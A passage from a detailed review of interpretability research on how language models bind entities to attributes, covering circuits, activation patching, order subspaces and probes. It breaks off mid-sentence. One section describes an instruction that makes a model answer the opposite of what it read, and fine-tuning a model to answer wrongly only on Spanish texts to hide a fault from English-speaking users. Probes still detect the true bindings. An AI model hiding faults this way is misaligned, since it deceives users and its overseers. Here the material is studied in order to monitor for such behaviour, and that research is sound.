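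| Model | Full model | LLaMA-7B's circuit | Goat's circuit | FLoat's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

LLaMA-7B's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.97 in Vicuna, 0.89 in Goat and 0.88 in FLoat. In Goat and FLoat, the two arithmetic models, the circuit alone does the task better than the full LLaMA-7B model, so fine-tuning improved heads that the base model already used for it.

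A faithfulness of 0.89 is less impressive than it sounds, though, because unmodified LLaMA-7B already has 80% of Goat's accuracy. The old circuit recovers 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained, and it recovers 6 points in FLoat. The rest of the improvement depends on other heads.

The circuits found in Goat and FLoat are much larger, with 175 heads each. Prakash and colleagues describe them as approximate supersets of the original circuit and conclude that fine-tuning added components. However, each contains only 54 of the original 72 heads and lacks 13 of the 40 value fetchers. The circuits are also larger partly because the researchers kept 200 heads before pruning in these models and only 90 in LLaMA-7B.

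The additional heads probably aren't new to the task either. Goat's circuit scores 0.77 when run with LLaMA-7B's original weights, compared with 0.66 for the full model, so many of these heads could apparently help with the task before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-7B also has heads that make the correct answer less likely, and that averaging out everything outside Goat's circuit removes the influence of those heads.

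The groups have the same roles in all four models. When the researchers patched the heads they had identified in LLaMA-7B, the value fetchers still carried the object, and the detectors and transmitters still carried the place. The value fetchers worked better after fine-tuning, by up to 20% in Goat. Searching for roles in the larger circuits gave the same result for the added heads.

### Moving activations between models

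To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which uses two models and one text rather than one model and two texts. They ran Goat on a prompt, saved the outputs of a group of heads, and substituted them for the outputs of the same heads in LLaMA-7B as it processed the same prompt. They then repeated this with FLoat in place of Goat.

Patching the value fetchers raised LLaMA-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned model. Patching the position transmitters also raised it substantially, though less.

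LLaMA-7B could use these activations even though another model had produced them. If fine-tuning had moved the information into different directions, LLaMA-7B's later layers could not have used it. This is good evidence that the models encode places and objects in the same way, as one would expect if fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism.

The value fetchers write the answer to the output, so their activations include the benefit of any improvements earlier in the model. The gain from patching them therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning improved these heads themselves. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that cross-model activation patching shows where information takes effect while a model runs, which need not be where training changed the weights.

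The result for the transmitters is more informative. They carry a position, and LLaMA-7B's own value fetchers still have to find the object, which they did correctly more often when the position came from a fine-tuned model. So at least part of the improvement comes from how clearly the model represents the position, and this is the main basis for the claim that fine-tuning improved its handling of positional information. The researchers suspect that both the added heads and better encoding in the shared ones contribute, but they didn't separate the two.

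*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) notes that patching can mislead when the activations are unlike any the receiving model would produce, or when they trigger normally dormant pathways. LLaMA-7B's higher accuracy shows that it *can* use the better signal, but some of that gain may come through a pathway that neither model normally uses.

### Does the claim hold for later training?

This evidence comes from one base model, three fine-tuned versions and one task. LLaMA-7B could already do the task fairly well, so there was already a mechanism for fine-tuning to strengthen. None of the three fine-tuned models had gone through the reinforcement learning that developers now use, in which a model produces answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Prakash and colleagues say they would need to test more tasks and models to know whether their result is typical.

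*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites this work as part of the evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits to a model's existing circuits, and infers that training a model to refuse harmful requests may be easy to undo.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, tested fine-tuning on five kinds of maths problem where the base model starts out weak. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to 79% on sums and differences within 300, and from 19% to 91% on least common multiples. The components in the circuits changed little, while the connections between them (edges) changed two to three times as much.

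This finding is compatible with that of Prakash and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues present the two as a contrast. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads and left all the connections between them in place, so their test could not have detected a rewiring of the same heads. Some of the difference between edges and components is also expected, since a component normally stays in a circuit as long as any of its edges does. Still, a circuit can keep the same heads without keeping the same mechanism, and the heads may be all that fine-tuning preserves when a model learns something it could hardly do before.

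*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) provides newer behavioural evidence by comparing OLMo 2 models before and after instruction tuning. Scores on an explicit, question-and-answer test of entity tracking rose by up to 52.4 points. Scores on an implicit test didn't improve, and the 1B model's fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Fine-tuning may therefore make a model better at expressing bindings that the base model already represented. This can't fully explain the improvement in Goat and FLoat, because patching clearer position information into LLaMA-7B wouldn't have helped if its only weakness had been in expressing the answer.

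Two studies from 2026 examine the internals of newer models, but they study a different behaviour, in which the model gives up a correct answer because the prompt suggests a wrong one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the effects of individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. Regressing the tuned model's effects on the base model's gives a slope of 1.01 for the late heads that retrieve the answer, which means almost no change. The slope is 1.33 for the early heads that carry the user's opinion, and the ten strongest of these in the tuned model have more than twice the effect they had in the base model.

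*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) included reinforcement learning in its analysis, using checkpoints that the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 projects publish from successive stages of training. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into a finished model hardly changed how often it followed the suggestion. The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of suggestions in 12 of 13 comparisons.

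To find out how, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints from before and after that stage, in six middle layers just below the heads that read the suggested option. In both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, this moved the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In Tulu-3, swapping their first set of control layers moved it nearly as far. They later realised that those controls included a layer with an important head from the circuit, and new controls without that layer moved it much less.

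In both studies, as in the box experiments, the later heads could make use of a stronger signal from earlier layers. The studies make it more plausible that much of today's fine-tuning adjusts existing circuits, even when it includes reinforcement learning. But neither study follows a binding circuit through such training, and how training affects the number of bindings a model can hold is a separate question.

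### One binding circuit or several

Prakash and colleagues searched for a single circuit for the whole task. Such a search averages over many prompts, so it returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* with an equal mix of box prompts and addition problems.

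In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit did not work on boxes, and the boxes circuit barely worked on addition. The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits. Just over a quarter of its edges were in both separate circuits, and 70% were in only one. So a high faithfulness score doesn't prove that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

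The researchers then made 17 versions of the box task. Seven varied the number of object-box pairs from two to eight, and eight used eight pairs but each asked about a different position. One put periods between the pairs instead of commas, and one identified the boxes by colour instead of by letter. The researchers looked for a circuit in each version and tested it on versions that differed in only one of these respects.

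The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each version, Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to estimate how much each edge mattered and kept the top 5%. They defined faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m measures how far the model prefers the correct object to wrong ones, and "empty" means that every component receives activations from a prompt about a box that isn't in the list. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 4 for the circuit under test, the score is 0.75. A circuit that prefers the correct object more strongly than the full model scores above 1.

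Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure only if the transferred circuit scored below the circuit found on the target version itself by more than the score could vary from resampling the 200 test prompts.

| Model | Pairs of versions | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 19 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 9 | 39 | 2 |

Most circuits carried over in only one direction. The next table lists some of the individual scores, with the score of the target version's own circuit in brackets.

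| Circuit found on → tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pairs → 8 pairs | 0.79 (0.92) | 0.68 (1.06) |
| 8 pairs → 2 pairs | 0.87 (0.65) | 1.98 (1.11) |
| 1st position → 8th | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.27 (0.93) |
| 8th position → 1st | 0.79 (0.97) | 1.22 (0.80) |
| Commas → periods | 0.79 (0.70) | 1.07 (0.45) |
| Periods → commas | 0.47 (0.65) | 0.53 (1.10) |
| Letters → colours | 0.73 (0.83) | – |
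| Colours → letters | 0.68 (0.65) | – |

Circuits found on long lists also work on short ones, but those found on short lists work less well on long ones. Perhaps a long list requires everything a short list does and more. The two-pair circuit in Qwen should be interpreted cautiously because the model does badly on that task, answering only 68% of two-pair prompts correctly, compared with 98% of five-pair prompts.

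The circuit found on prompts with periods did poorly on prompts with commas in both models, even though changing the separator leaves the pairing untouched. In Qwen, this circuit was already poor, recovering less than half of the model's preference even on prompts with periods. Switching from letters to colours lowered Llama's score by 0.10, which is within the noise for its box prompts. Qwen's scores for colours were too unstable to use.

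The circuits differ most clearly by queried position. All three pairs that failed in both directions include the eighth and last position. It is paired with the first position in Llama, and with the third and fourth in Qwen. The result for the fourth position in Qwen is marginal because one of its two shortfalls was 5.9 points, just above the noise level of 5.3. But Qwen's circuits for the first six positions scored only 0.27 to 0.63 on the eighth, while the circuit for the seventh scored 0.82.

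The overlap between circuits follows the same pattern. Rai and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. In Qwen, the overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. Two random sets of edges would score 0.026, so even the circuits for the most distant positions share far more edges than expected by chance. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 0.58, so a score of 1 isn't a realistic standard.

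These results are more consistent with a common core, plus additions or different connections for particular positions, than with entirely separate circuits. They also depend heavily on the method used to score edges. With a simpler method, Qwen's circuits for different list lengths had a median faithfulness of only 0.13 on their own prompts.

Rai and colleagues also grouped prompts by which edges mattered for each one, without using information about which version a prompt came from. For the three pairs of positions where transfer failed in both directions, 87% to 99% of the prompts fell into groups made up mostly of prompts from one position, compared with 50% for random assignment. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the groups were often no more distinct than random ones.

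LLaMA-7B's 72 heads may implement several related methods of finding an object, since Prakash and colleagues did not search for heads separately for each queried position. Oh and Demberg found that Gemma and Llama models use the same strategy for boxes whose contents change, but that corresponding groups of heads have different roles in the two families.

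## Order subspaces, relational cells and probes that read out bindings

Feng and Steinhardt found that moving a name or a country to another token position hardly affects which name the model pairs with which country. Prakash and colleagues found heads that carry an object's place in the list, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call retrieval by this place "positional". These findings are compatible because token position and place in the list are different kinds of position.

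Token position counts tokens from the start of the text, while the order index counts entity groups. Feng and Steinhardt changed only the token position, so an order index already present in the activation would have moved with the activation. Testing whether the tag encodes the order index required changing the index itself.

### A direction that puts the boxes in order

Dai and colleagues used 1,000 texts, each describing seven boxes with one object in each. They saved the activation at the box label in the question, such as the Z in "Box Z contains the", and applied principal component analysis. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, most clearly in layer 8, the activations lined up along one component in the order the boxes were mentioned, whichever letters labeled them. In early and late layers, they were jumbled.

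The researchers then shifted the label's activation along this component. If B projects an activation x onto the first two components, the new activation is

x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

where v is one step along the component, β is the number of steps and α sets the strength of the edit. The term αBᵀBx is the same however many steps they add, so any difference between adding one step and adding two comes from βv.

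The question was always about the first box, and each extra step should move the answer one place down the list. These are Llama 2 7B's answers for a text in which Box Z contains the coffee:

| Steps added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted answer | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Actual answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

Dai and colleagues explain the repeated "map" by noting that each place in the list covers a range of values along the component, so steps of a fixed size can land in the same range twice or skip one.

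Dai and colleagues give 18 such examples, covering boxes and five other relations, such as "is sold by". Of the 108 edits in these examples, 88 produced the predicted object and the other 20 produced one of its neighbours. The examples may be better than average, and the overall success rates are charted without percentages. They do report that after three steps, the object three places down the list became the main answer.

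Dai and colleagues found the same kind of direction, with similar effects, in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B, Pythia 6.9B and FLoat-7B, the model that Prakash and colleagues had fine-tuned on arithmetic. Edits raised the score of the fifth object about twice as much in FLoat as in Llama 2. Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the model more sensitive to the order index. But they used α = 5 for FLoat and α = 3 for Llama 2, and edited different layers. FLoat was also fine-tuned from the original LLaMA rather than Llama 2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

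### Order without position

Boxes mentioned later also have later token positions, so the component could have encoded token position rather than order. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding filler phrases of different lengths before the list. A label's value along the component correlated strongly with its order index and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

They also repeated a fixed clause before some of the boxes, so that the second box in one text and the third box in another had the same token position. The labels still lined up by order. The repeated clause didn't raise the index of later boxes, so the index seems to count different boxes rather than clauses.

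In another test, they inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. If the edit changed the token position, one step would direct the model to an "ah" instead of the second object. But the edits worked much as before.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the component encodes that the box *contains* the object. They rewrote the texts to mention an apple and Box E in the same order but say that the two were in different places. The values for objects and boxes were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. The component therefore encodes mostly order, and the model must represent the relation somewhere else.

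All these activations come from the question. The experiments don't show how the model writes the index at the boxes in the description or which heads use it to find the object. Dai and colleagues also inferred the change in the binding tag from the model's answers, without observing the tag directly.

A model may also store the order index in several places and use only some of them. In the undated blog post *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, jackransome studied Qwen3-14B with stories about up to six people and their drinks. Linear probes at the names identified each person's place in the order with 98% accuracy, but swapping the probes' three main directions between two names did not change the answer at any layer tested. The author calls these results preliminary.

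The author then used gradient descent to search directly for three directions whose exchange would reverse the answer. Exchanging them reversed the answer on 86% of held-out prompts. At the last token, exchanging the probes' directions changed 60% of the answers, and exchanging the trained directions changed 88%.

The trained directions at the last token also arranged the order indices along a curve whose shape depended on the number of people in the story. If this result holds up, a step that moves the answer by one place in a short list might not do so in a long one. Dai and colleagues always used seven pairs, so they could not have seen this.

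### Cells for entities and relations

An order index for entities isn't enough when a text gives several facts of the same kind about each person. Suppose Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Austin and Berlin are both cities linked to Jose, so a tag for Jose can't distinguish them.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) proposes that the model indexes entities and relations separately, each in the order the text introduces them. A cell is a region of activation space that corresponds to one entity index and one relation index.

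| | Born in (relation 1) | Lives in (relation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sean (entity 1) | Phoenix (1, 1) | Perm (1, 2) |
| Jose (entity 2) | Austin (2, 1) | Berlin (2, 2) |

The researchers asked questions as analogies, such as "Sean to Perm, Jose to?". A question containing "Jose lives in" would have let the model find the answer by matching words. According to the researchers, the model gets relation 2 from "Perm" and entity 2 from "Jose", then combines them at the last token to retrieve the city in cell (2, 2), which is Berlin.

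To find the cells, Dai and colleagues took the activations at the attributes, such as the four cities, from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used partial least squares regression, which finds directions in the activations that vary with the two indices. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. Plotted along the first two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with one direction for entities and the other for relations.

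They then moved an attribute's activation around this plane while leaving the rest of the text alone. If W projects activations onto the plane and p is the target point, the edit is

h* = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh)

If the directions are orthogonal and have length one, and α is 1, the new activation lies exactly at p. For example, an edit can move Berlin from (2, 2) to (2, 1), where Austin should be. The model should then be less likely to answer "Berlin" when asked where Jose lives. Dai and colleagues sampled 10,000 target points and found that the score for the correct attribute was highest inside its own cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away.

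Editing the question should also change which cell the model reads. In "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?", raising the relation index at "Phoenix" from 1 to 2 should change the answer from Austin to Berlin. In "Jose to Berlin, Sean to?", raising the entity index at "Sean" should change the answer from Perm to Berlin. The researchers tested both kinds of edit, and also edited the indices at the last token. In each case, the original answer's score fell and the expected answer's score rose, but these scores don't measure how often the final answer changes.

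In a control experiment, increasingly strong disturbances to the attribute activations sharply reduced accuracy when applied along the cell directions, but hardly changed it when applied along random ones.

### Is the relation index just a count?

Dai and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts about the second and third people but left the first person's facts alone. In the example, Jose's residence in Berlin would come before his birthplace. Berlin should still have relation index 2, because Sean's facts introduced the relations in the original order. Directions fitted to the shuffled texts predicted the indices in the original texts well, with an R² of about 0.8, and the reverse also worked. So the index isn't simply the order of the facts about each person.

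The relation index also seems to contain some information about what the relation means, so it isn't purely a count of relations. In another set of texts, people "work as" and "serve as" some things and "hate being" and "dislike being" others. Attributes were closer together in the fitted space when their relations had similar meanings.

The cells' positions also change with the subject of the text. For instance, directions fitted to texts about cities don't reliably predict the indices in texts about occupations. The researchers improved the predictions by adding the average difference between the two subjects to the activations. However, they calculated a separate difference for each cell, using activations whose indices they already knew. This automatically lines up the cells' averages, so the improvement by itself is weak evidence that the two grids have the same structure.

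If the shift were the same for every cell, the differences between tags would carry over from one subject to another. That would fit Feng and Steinhardt's finding that difference vectors transfer between tasks.

Dai and colleagues also tried their method on a standard collection of real documents. They could find the indices only when the text resembled their training examples.

### Finding which tags match

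Feng and colleagues developed propositional probes to read a model's bindings, so that researchers can compare the model's answers with what it has represented about the text. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probes should produce the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the activations alone.

The main difficulty is matching a person with an attribute. Feng and Steinhardt's averages give the difference between two name tags, Δ_E, and between two country tags, Δ_A. They don't show how a name tag relates to the country tag it goes with, because the two need not be the same vector. Feng and colleagues assume that there is a matrix H for which b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′) is large only when k and k′ are the same ID. They estimated it from texts about two people in Tulu-2-13B:

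1. Add half of the difference vectors to the first name and country, and subtract half from the second. Both pairs now have the same tag, midway between the original two, and the model can only guess.
2. Add a small vector x to the first name and subtract it from the second. Do the same to the countries with another vector, y.
3. Ask where each person lives and average the probabilities of the two correct answers. This gives F(x, y), which is 0.5 when x and y are zero.
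4. Calculate how the effect of changing x depends on y. This is the mixed second derivative of F, part of what mathematicians call its Hessian, and it gives H up to a scaling factor.

As a simplified example, suppose that x and y are single numbers and F = 0.5 + 0.1xy. Changing only the names leaves F at 0.5, because the countries still have identical tags. Setting both x and y to 1 raises F to 0.6, while setting one to 1 and the other to −1 lowers it to 0.4. The first derivatives at zero are both 0, because F changes only when x and y are both nonzero. The mixed second derivative is 0.1, which is the strength of the match.

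In the model, x and y each have 5,120 dimensions. Feng and colleagues decomposed H into USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are pairs of directions for names and attributes and S contains their strengths. They kept the strongest 50 directions and defined the binding similarity of two activations as

d(z₁, z₂) = z₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ z₂

They used the name directions, U, for both activations, which they took from layer 15. They suspect that a name and its attribute have the same tag at that layer, and that the attribute's tag changes before the model uses it at about layer 30.

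To test whether these directions matter for binding, they exchanged the part of the activations along them between two names in texts about three people. The model's answers switched, even for the third person, although the texts used to find H had only two people. Random directions didn't have this effect. Directions trained with gradient descent on texts about two people could exchange the first and second tags but not the second and third, so in this case fitting to the desired answers had found directions too specific to the training texts.

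The similarity scores also worked for indirect references. When a text introduced Greg and Laura and then mentioned "the former" and "the latter", those words had the same tags as the people they referred to, even when "the latter" came first. So the tag cannot simply follow the order of mentions.

But in a text about three people, the scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third. Some of the 50 directions may have nothing to do with binding. Exchanging them would be harmless, but they would still add noise to the similarity score.

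### From matching words to propositions

Feng and colleagues built domain probes to detect the relevant words, one each for names, countries, foods and occupations. Each probe compares the activation at a token with a vector for every word in its domain and returns the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough. For each attribute found, the method then selects the name with the highest binding similarity.

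The type of attribute determines the relation, since an occupation must go with WorksAs and a country with LivesIn. Type wouldn't distinguish the relations for Sean and Jose, whose birthplaces and homes are all cities.

Every test text contains three facts about each of two people. Feng and colleagues used texts from a template, then had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite them as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They took both the vectors for the words and the binding directions from template texts, but adjusted the thresholds for recognising words on separate stories and translations.

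They compared the probes with asking the model about each fact. The exact-match score is the share of texts for which the output contains all six facts and no other propositions. The Jaccard index is more lenient. It is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number in either.

| Text | Asking the model: exact match | Asking the model: Jaccard | Probes: exact match | Probes: Jaccard |
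|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Story | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |

A method that finds every attribute but assigns them all to the same person gets three of six facts right and adds three false ones, for a Jaccard index of 3/9, or 0.33. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding directions with random ones, the score on template texts was also 0.33. The high scores in the table therefore depend on matching the tags.

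Many of the errors on stories come from mistakes in recognising words rather than in binding them. The probe for each domain found exactly the right words in 85% to 99% of the stories. If the probes' errors were independent, all four would be right in 68% of the stories, which isn't far above the 55% for which the complete set of facts was right. In Spanish, the probe for foods was right only 58% of the time.

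### When the answers are wrong

Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite" before the texts and tested both methods again. They also fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as an attacker might do to hide a fault from English-speaking users.

| Text and change | Asking the model: exact match | Asking the model: Jaccard | Probes: exact match | Probes: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
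| Template, added instruction | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Story, added instruction | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, added instruction | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, fine-tuned model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The instruction came before the facts, so it could have changed how the model represented them. But the probes' scores barely changed, so the correct bindings were still there when the model gave wrong answers. Fine-tuning lowered the probes' Jaccard index on Spanish from 0.78 to 0.68, a far smaller effect than it had on the answers.

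Both tests make the model answer incorrectly after it has read a clear text. They don't show that the probes would help if the model represented the text incorrectly in the first place. In that case, the probes should reproduce the error.

The experiment on gender bias comes closer to this situation. In one text, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and the person in Singapore is male and the one in Canada is female. Feng and colleagues asked the model for the CEO's gender and also used the probe to compare the CEO's binding similarity to "male" and "female". Both methods were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but the probe was much less biased. They infer that stereotypes influence both the binding and how the model uses it to answer.

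Dai and colleagues later used their cells on the same kind of text, predicting from the activation at "female" which person it belonged to. They were right 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it didn't, so any bias in the binding itself is probably small. They compared their accuracy with published results from Tulu-2-13B, but the models in their own study were newer. Their better score may come partly from that difference.

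### Unusual word order and changing facts

The order index also matters for these probes. Feng and colleagues inserted long descriptions between a name and its country, as in "Alice, a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants, lives in Germany", and the probes did just as well. The probes also worked in all of the several orders of names and attributes they tried, except a nested order, in which one pair encloses the other. The model's answers became less reliable in unusual orders too, so Feng and colleagues suspect that the order affects the model's bindings and not just the probes.

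The texts in all these experiments state facts that never change. Feng and colleagues' probes in *Monitoring Latent World States* assemble a complete description of the situation from separate tokens, though the title may suggest that the model itself keeps one. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects move between boxes, and finds no consistent record of every box's contents at the last token in Llama-3.1-70B.

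## Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval in long lists

An order index is useful only if the model can distinguish it from neighbouring indices, which gets harder as the list grows. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, a set of conference slides by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, reports tests on lists of up to twenty entity groups. Accuracy stayed above 98% as the lists grew, but the models relied less and less on position, so they must have had other ways to find the answer.

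The study covers nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and ten tasks. In the box task, a group consists of an object and a box. In the other nine tasks, a group has three members, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question names any two members and asks for the third. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B did all ten tasks, while the other seven models did only the box and music tasks.

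### Three ways to find the answer

Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is then asked what Tim loves. In positional retrieval, the last token carries the order index of Tim's group, and the model retrieves the food from the fourth group. In lexical retrieval, the last token carries the name "Tim", and the model retrieves the food bound to that name. In reflexive retrieval, the last token carries a pointer to "tea" itself, and the model follows the pointer to that word in the list.

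All three kinds of retrieval give the same answer here, so the experimenters distinguish them with the patch described earlier, in which the last token's vector comes from a text where Ann and pie are the second group and the question is about Ann.

| Retrieval | What the patched vector carries | Where it leads in the original list | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The index 2 | Group 2, Joe and jam | Jam |
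| Lexical | The name Ann | Group 1, Ann and ale | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to pie | Group 3, Pete and pie | Pie |

Most people would probably expect a model to use lexical retrieval. It works for "What does Tim love?" because "tea" comes after "Tim" in the list, so the representation of "tea" can include Tim's name. The model can then use that name to retrieve "tea" at the last token.

"Who loves tea?" is harder, because the target entity now comes before the query entity and, as noted earlier, can't contain anything about it.

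Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model gets around this in three steps:

1. An attention head copies a pointer to "Tim" from that token to "tea".
2. The "tea" in the question attends to the "tea" in the list and picks up the pointer, which then moves on to the last token.
3. The last token follows the pointer back to "Tim" and retrieves the name.

This retrieval is called reflexive because the pointer starts at the token it points to. Researchers studying false-belief stories use the term "lookback" for matching such a pointer with an earlier token.

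If this is right, the two kinds of question should depend on different attention paths. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the entity in the question. When the target came first in its group, blocking attention to the entity's earlier mention and the token just after it in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the target came after the query entity, accuracy was still 90% even with attention to every entity in the list blocked in every layer. Lexical retrieval needs only the name in the question.

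Gur-Arieh and colleagues swapped activations at the entities in the list and found that Gemma 2 2B uses the reflexive information stored there in layers 6 to 12 and the positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19. This order fits the path of a reflexive pointer, which has to go through the question before it reaches the last token and so has to leave the list earlier.

### A pointer or the finished answer

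The answer "pie" could come from a vector that carried either a pointer or the finished answer. To distinguish these, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the other text so that its answer did not occur in the original list. For instance, Ann might love cod instead of pie. A vector that contains the finished answer should make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to cod would have nothing to retrieve because the word isn't in the original list.

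Patching Gemma 2 2B at the last layer before it retrieves the answer did not make it give the absent word, but patching it one layer later did. The model therefore has no general rule against answering with words that aren't in the text, so such a rule can't explain the result at the earlier layer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the earlier layer because patching there doesn't copy a finished answer, so the design partly explains why "cod" is missing. The same patch does produce the other text's answer when that word is in the original list, which is more informative. Something in the vector identifies the word, but the model still needs to find it in the list.

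Blocking attention gave results consistent with this. When the last token couldn't attend to the word that the pointer led to, the patched model no longer produced that word. Blocking attention one layer later made no difference.

They also replaced the name in the other text's question with one missing from the original list, such as Max for Ann. This removes lexical retrieval, just as "cod" removes reflexive retrieval. In both cases, the model fell back on position, and its answers were scattered around the patched index.

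### Twenty groups

The earlier figure of about 20% understates the influence of position in the middle of a twenty-group list, because it counts only exact matches. Many answers matched none of the three predictions, and these were concentrated near the patched index. If the vector carries the index 10, for example, the model may well choose an item from group 9 or 11. The average scores for each group show the same pattern. They peak sharply at the patched index when it is near either end of the list, and form a broad hump when it is in the middle.

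Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained probes to read a group's index from the activations at the entity tokens and the last token. The first and last groups were easy to separate, but the middle ones overlapped, and they overlapped more as the lists grew from five groups to twenty.

Lexical and reflexive retrieval compensate to different degrees, depending on the target's place in its group. Reflexive retrieval helps most when the target comes first, and lexical retrieval helps most when it comes last. Both contribute when the target is in the middle, where the question names one member before it and one after it.

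Lists with more groups also contain more words, so length alone could have caused the blur. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by padding shorter lists with filler until they were as long as a list of twenty groups. The results changed only slightly, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens, at least at this length. Choosing each group's wording at random from twelve phrasings, such as "was left in" and "ended up in", also made no difference. Larger Qwen models used position more effectively than smaller ones.

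The model is right more than 98% of the time despite its blurred index because, in ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed patches in which position agreed with either the pointer or the name, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the answer on which the two agreed. If the name or pointer can identify the exact item, the index only has to favour the right part of the list.

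The mechanisms also affect one another. When a name leads to a group near the patched index, the effect of the name becomes stronger and the effect of position becomes weaker. When the group is far from the index, neither effect changes the other. A pointer to a nearby group suppresses the effect of the name.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a causal model that gives each group i a score:

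Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref(i_R) · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval lead to. N is the height at i of a Gaussian centred at i_P with standard deviation σ. 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for group i_L and 0 for all others, so the lexical term is "one-hot". The reflexive term is one-hot at i_R. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

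The width of the bell curve depends on the place in a list of n groups:

σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

This allows it to be narrow at the ends and wide in the middle.

In the example with four groups, position leads to group 2, the name to group 1 and the pointer to group 3. Suppose, using invented weights, that w_pos = 10, w_lex = 2, w_ref = 1 and σ = 1.

| Answer | Position | Name | Pointer | Score | Probability |
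|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ale (group 1) | 2.42 | 2 | 0 | 4.42 | 0.49 |
| Jam (group 2) | 3.99 | 0 | 0 | 3.99 | 0.32 |
| Pie (group 3) | 2.42 | 0 | 1 | 3.42 | 0.18 |
| Tea (group 4) | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

Jam has the highest positional score, but ale is more probable because, as a neighbour, it gets most of that score plus the score for the name. If σ is 0.5, with the same weights, the probability of jam rises to 0.99. A narrower bell curve is also taller, since the area under it stays the same. The formula can therefore give position a strong effect at the ends of the list and a weak effect in the middle with a single value of w_pos.

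The researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of twenty groups and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and kept 15% for the final test. The formula has 44 parameters: twenty weights each for names and pointers, one for position and three for the width.

They measured fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task, by the target's place in its group:

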